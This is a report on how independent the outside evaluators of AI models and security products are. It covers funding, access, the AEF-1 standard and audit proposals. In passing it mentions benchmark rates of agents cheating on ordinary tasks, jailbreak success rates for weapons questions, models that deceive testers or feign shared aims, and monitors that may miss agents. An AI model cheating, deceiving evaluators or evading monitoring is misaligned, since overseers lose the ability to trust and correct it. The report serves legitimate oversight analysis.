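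Testers can make mistakes too. In February 2017, CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, a commercial testing company, from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's software. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published them. In a 2019 settlement, NSS Labs retracted the results and said that its test had been incomplete and the product had not been properly configured.

In 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing, partly through licence terms. It dropped the case in 2019 and closed in 2020. A company with the same name published the guardrail-testing framework described earlier.

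In 2018, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began running its ATT&CK evaluations, which imitate the methods of known hacking groups and record what each security product detects at each step. MITRE publishes detailed results but no overall scores or rankings, so vendors calculate their own.

Suppose an attack has 100 steps. One product records all 100 but raises clear alerts for only 60, while another records 95 and raises alerts for 90. The first company can truthfully advertise "100% visibility", and the second can truthfully say it raised the most alerts, but the second product would probably be more useful to a busy security team.

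MITRE added a false-alarm test to its evaluation in 2024, which made it harder for a product to look good by raising alerts about everything. In 2025, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which had all taken part before, stayed out. Vendors can have good reasons to skip a test that takes months of their engineers' time, but buyers still lose the comparison. SecureIQLab's planned guardrail test would reduce this problem by not letting vendors withdraw simply because their products had done badly.

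## How independent are outside evaluators of the companies they test?

The best-known outside evaluators of AI models all depend in some way on the companies they test. Gray Swan sells services to several of them. METR and Transluce, two non-profits, have not charged them for evaluations but need their permission to study unreleased models and internal records. These ties don't show that any published result is wrong. Some are hard to avoid, because an evaluator with no contact with a company can test only what the company sells to everyone. Others, such as discussing a job with a company while evaluating it, would be much easier to prohibit.

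### How dependence arises

| Tie | How it could soften a report |
|---|---|
| Payment | The company may not hire a harsh evaluator again |
| Future access | The company may not invite a harsh evaluator back, even if no money changes hands |
| Control over publication | The company can cut or delay findings |
| Staff movement | An evaluator may want a job at the company, or may be judging former colleagues |
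| Shared investors or donors | The people who fund the evaluator may lose money if the company does badly |
| Ownership | The owner profits when its own models score well, as OpenAI could from Promptfoo's tests |

An evaluator can also stay quiet even when no one censors it. Irregular, for example, timed its account of the 2026 break-ins to suit its clients' own disclosures.

These ties can skew results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators test the same model and, because some are stricter than others, find 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 serious faults, an average of six. If the company invites back only the two that found the fewest, and they are as strict as before, they will find an average of three in an equally faulty model next year.

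AI companies choose who gets access to their unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on companies' own tests or on outside firms the companies choose. This is overstated, because government institutes also test models and anyone can test a released one.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

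Gray Swan launched its tracker in early December 2026. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks measure how well a model resists people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and others measure how agents behave while working for users. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It collects new attacks through its Arena competitions, which keep the models anonymous.

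The table shows three of the newest reports. The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards. The last gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
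| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models for cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

OpenAI, whose model came first, is a Gray Swan customer, as are Anthropic and Meta. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter has also sat on OpenAI's board. On December 2, Gray Swan added a "Meta credit" to the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed to it in some way. In the same update, Gray Swan added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it appears to be testing something of its own alongside other companies' models.

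None of this shows that the results are wrong. Companies that pay for a lot of testing may build safer models. Like other guardrail sellers, Gray Swan also has a reason to publish alarming results.

A less obvious risk is that customers become familiar with Gray Swan's kind of test. OpenAI, for example, already has attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. A developer that trained on such attacks could do better on the private items without seeing them, as PIGuard did well on BIPIA after training on similar documents.

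Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a way to report errors. Such a policy can commit Gray Swan to treating customers and non-customers alike, but outsiders can't check whether the company does so if only Gray Swan sees the test items.

Replication by an outside team would settle much of the doubt. The team could buy access to the models as an ordinary customer, borrow the private scenarios under a confidentiality agreement, and grade the runs without knowing which model produced them. If it ran each model 40 times in each of the 25 scenarios and got the same rates as Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 8 of 1,000 runs and Fable 5.2 in 41. The 95% intervals would be about 0.3–1.6% and 3.0–5.5%, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap this large. Intervals that accounted for the similarity between runs of the same scenario would be somewhat wider, because such runs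 tend to turn out alike.

Such a study would check how Gray Swan runs and grades its tests, but not its choice of scenarios. To check that choice, the second team would have to write 25 scenarios of its own and see whether the ranking stayed the same. Liu compared prompt-injection benchmarks and found that their rankings barely agreed, which suggests that the ranking might change.

### Who pays the non-profits

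METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it disclosed in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in that it accepts free API credits to run their models. The same month, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It could probably afford to pay for ordinary model use, so the credits should give companies little influence. Access to unreleased models could give them more, because METR can get it only from the companies.

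In 2025, Transluce got 32% of its revenue from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, both of which it studies, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were donations without conditions, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations in future, but it would disclose this and require the developer to do the same.

Many of the Anthropic donors probably own shares in the company, so a damaging report about it could reduce the wealth that supports Transluce. If their donations fell by half, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue. But employees who fund outside evaluators may well do so because they want strict tests.

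The policy leaves a gap by counting donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they donated. The 32% would not include someone who left Anthropic in May and donated in June.

Transluce has stricter rules. It does not own shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse or dependent.

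SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, sometimes asks companies to pay for an assessment. It never accepts money that depends on the result, and it discloses in each public report whether it received funding.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access similar to an employee's inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Testing the final version also reveals little about whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents, or how staff respond to warning signs. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, says tests of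 final versions couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

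| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, selected tests and records | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

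Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

OpenAI's pilot programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

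Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers the computing costs. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Both sides intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating access for the larger assessment while it writes its report on the pilot. This is a clear example of the future-access problem, which refusing payment does not address.

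Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. If it finds that this model deceives its testers and the released models don't, it can't tell the public. Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to arise from internal use.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's non-profit control, reports Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance. The committee may therefore act on a serious finding, even if the public never reads it. But Kolter co-founded a testing company, so if he still serves on the committee, he would be reading another evaluator's confidential report.

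OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay gives a company time to fix a dangerous fault, but a longer one can make a report out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a two-month delay could easily have pushed a report on the first model past the release of its replacement.

An evaluator with good access can at least tell readers whether the text missing from a public report matters. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report, as well as a draft of an internal review. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. In the review, METR tries to indicate where a conclusion relies on evidence that the public can't see.

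### Can METR check Anthropic?

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes a report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some staff from AI labs. Gyges says that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

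Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, likewise asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends on what oversight means. METR can publish the problems it finds, and the publicity may push Anthropic to act, but METR can't stop a release or impose a fine. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

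### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own independence. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

The standard's main requirements cover these points:

- **Control.** Section 2.2 says the company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
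- **A conflict policy.** Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce's disclosures about its donors are part of its policy.
- **Disclosure.** Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose possible conflicts clearly. Its checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.
- **Access.** The evaluator needs enough access and resources to do the work. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and says publicly if it thinks its access was insufficient.
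- **Freedom to reach conclusions.** The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis. The company can read SecureBio's reports in advance to identify confidential information.
- **Redactions.** Evaluators may withhold dangerous or confidential details. Under SecureBio's rules, a company can't use redactions to hide poor results, and readers learn whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

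Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several loopholes, including that the employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company at the same time. It misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

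Bak-Coleman describes an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company, yet the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also describes a person who left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's link leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered information that the checklist did not cover.

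The rule on control has a similar gap, because it covers the company under test but not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The panels that write American heart-disease guidelines have a stricter rule on ties to a competitor. Members with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

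Bak-Coleman also objects that the AEF-1 checklist can't address evaluators' hope of future access and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These examples show that the checklist misses conflicts of interest that people in other fields routinely ask about, but not that any evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's description of some evaluations as "clearly captured" therefore goes further than the evidence.

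Most of the gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could cover jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years, and investments by competitors. The wish for future access is harder to address, because no form can remove it. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing at the start to several assessments over, say, three years, and giving up the right to cancel them because of a bad report.

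### The Forum's stricter demands

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, asks for more than AEF-1. Under its conditions, AI companies could not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment could depend on the findings. Evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees, and would be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions were unflattering. Companies could redact reports only to protect certain critical interests, such as privacy and security, and only for a limited time.

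By this standard, Gray Swan's sales to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could disqualify it as an embedded evaluator at all three.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, announced eight weeks after the letter, doesn't meet the standard either. It gives Transluce much narrower access than a privileged employee has, and its ban on results about internal-only models appears to go beyond the redactions the letter would allow. Transluce may have been right to accept, since six weeks of limited access could reveal more than no access. But if Transluce, which chairs the Forum, couldn't get the Forum's minimum terms, other evaluators probably have little bargaining power.

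### How much contact is necessary?

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects more broadly to the whole network of evaluators. It argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have also attacked evaluators' ties to the movement.

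Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies being evaluated by groups funded by charities tied to the industry's investors. METR's own policy sets a similar test, which is whether full disclosure of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

The evaluators can reply that they need close contact with AI companies to do the work well. A person who has never worked with a leading model may not know which records to request or how to spot a misleading one. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise as well as independence, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Few people learn this without working at a laboratory or closely with one.

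This is a good argument for access and for hiring some former lab staff, but it doesn't justify every tie. An evaluator can be an expert without sharing an office building with the people it evaluates, discussing a job before finishing a report, or getting a third of its revenue from one company's employees. It may, however, struggle to find other donors who care as much about the subject.

Independence matters more when an evaluation relies on judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science can't yet support. When two experts can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is after seeing the same evidence, an evaluator's slight wish to please the company could change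 the conclusion without causing a visible error. Publishing the evidence helps because others can then judge it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having evaluators test specific safety claims. Evaluators can easily interpret a vague claim like "our monitoring is strong" in the company's favor. A claim that monitors check every action of every internal agent is easier to disprove, since one unmonitored agent would be enough. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

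### Proposals for more independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for leading AI companies in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, where auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

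Suppose a laboratory says it monitors all its internal agents. An auditor with little access might have to accept that claim, while one with more access could compare the monitoring logs with the laboratory's list of agents. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the laboratory hadn't left any agents off the list, which might require an independent record of what every computer in the data centre was doing.

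By these descriptions, METR's work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it covers enough of the company. Transluce's pilot is too narrow to reach that level because it covers only one group of OpenAI's tests.

The proposal addresses several of the ties described above. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who moved between laboratories and auditors would have to wait before working on certain audits. A waiting period would have kept the former OpenAI employee off METR's evaluation of OpenAI, but the evaluation would then have lacked that person's knowledge. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments already include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods."

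Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want audit findings to expire when important assumptions no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC. Their experience is useful, but stricter auditing could also bring their employers more work.

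Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a central clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund. The plan is inspired by TÜV, the German inspection organisations that began with steam boilers.

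If four laboratories each paid $5 million a year into such a fund, and the fund chose the evaluators, an evaluator would no longer lose its next job for writing a harsh report on one of them. That would remove much of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced under the old system. The laboratories could still threaten to stop paying, unless a law or a government purchasing rule required them to contribute. Each laboratory would also still decide what the evaluators could see, so the fund would need the power to report a refusal of access publicly or to withhold its approval.
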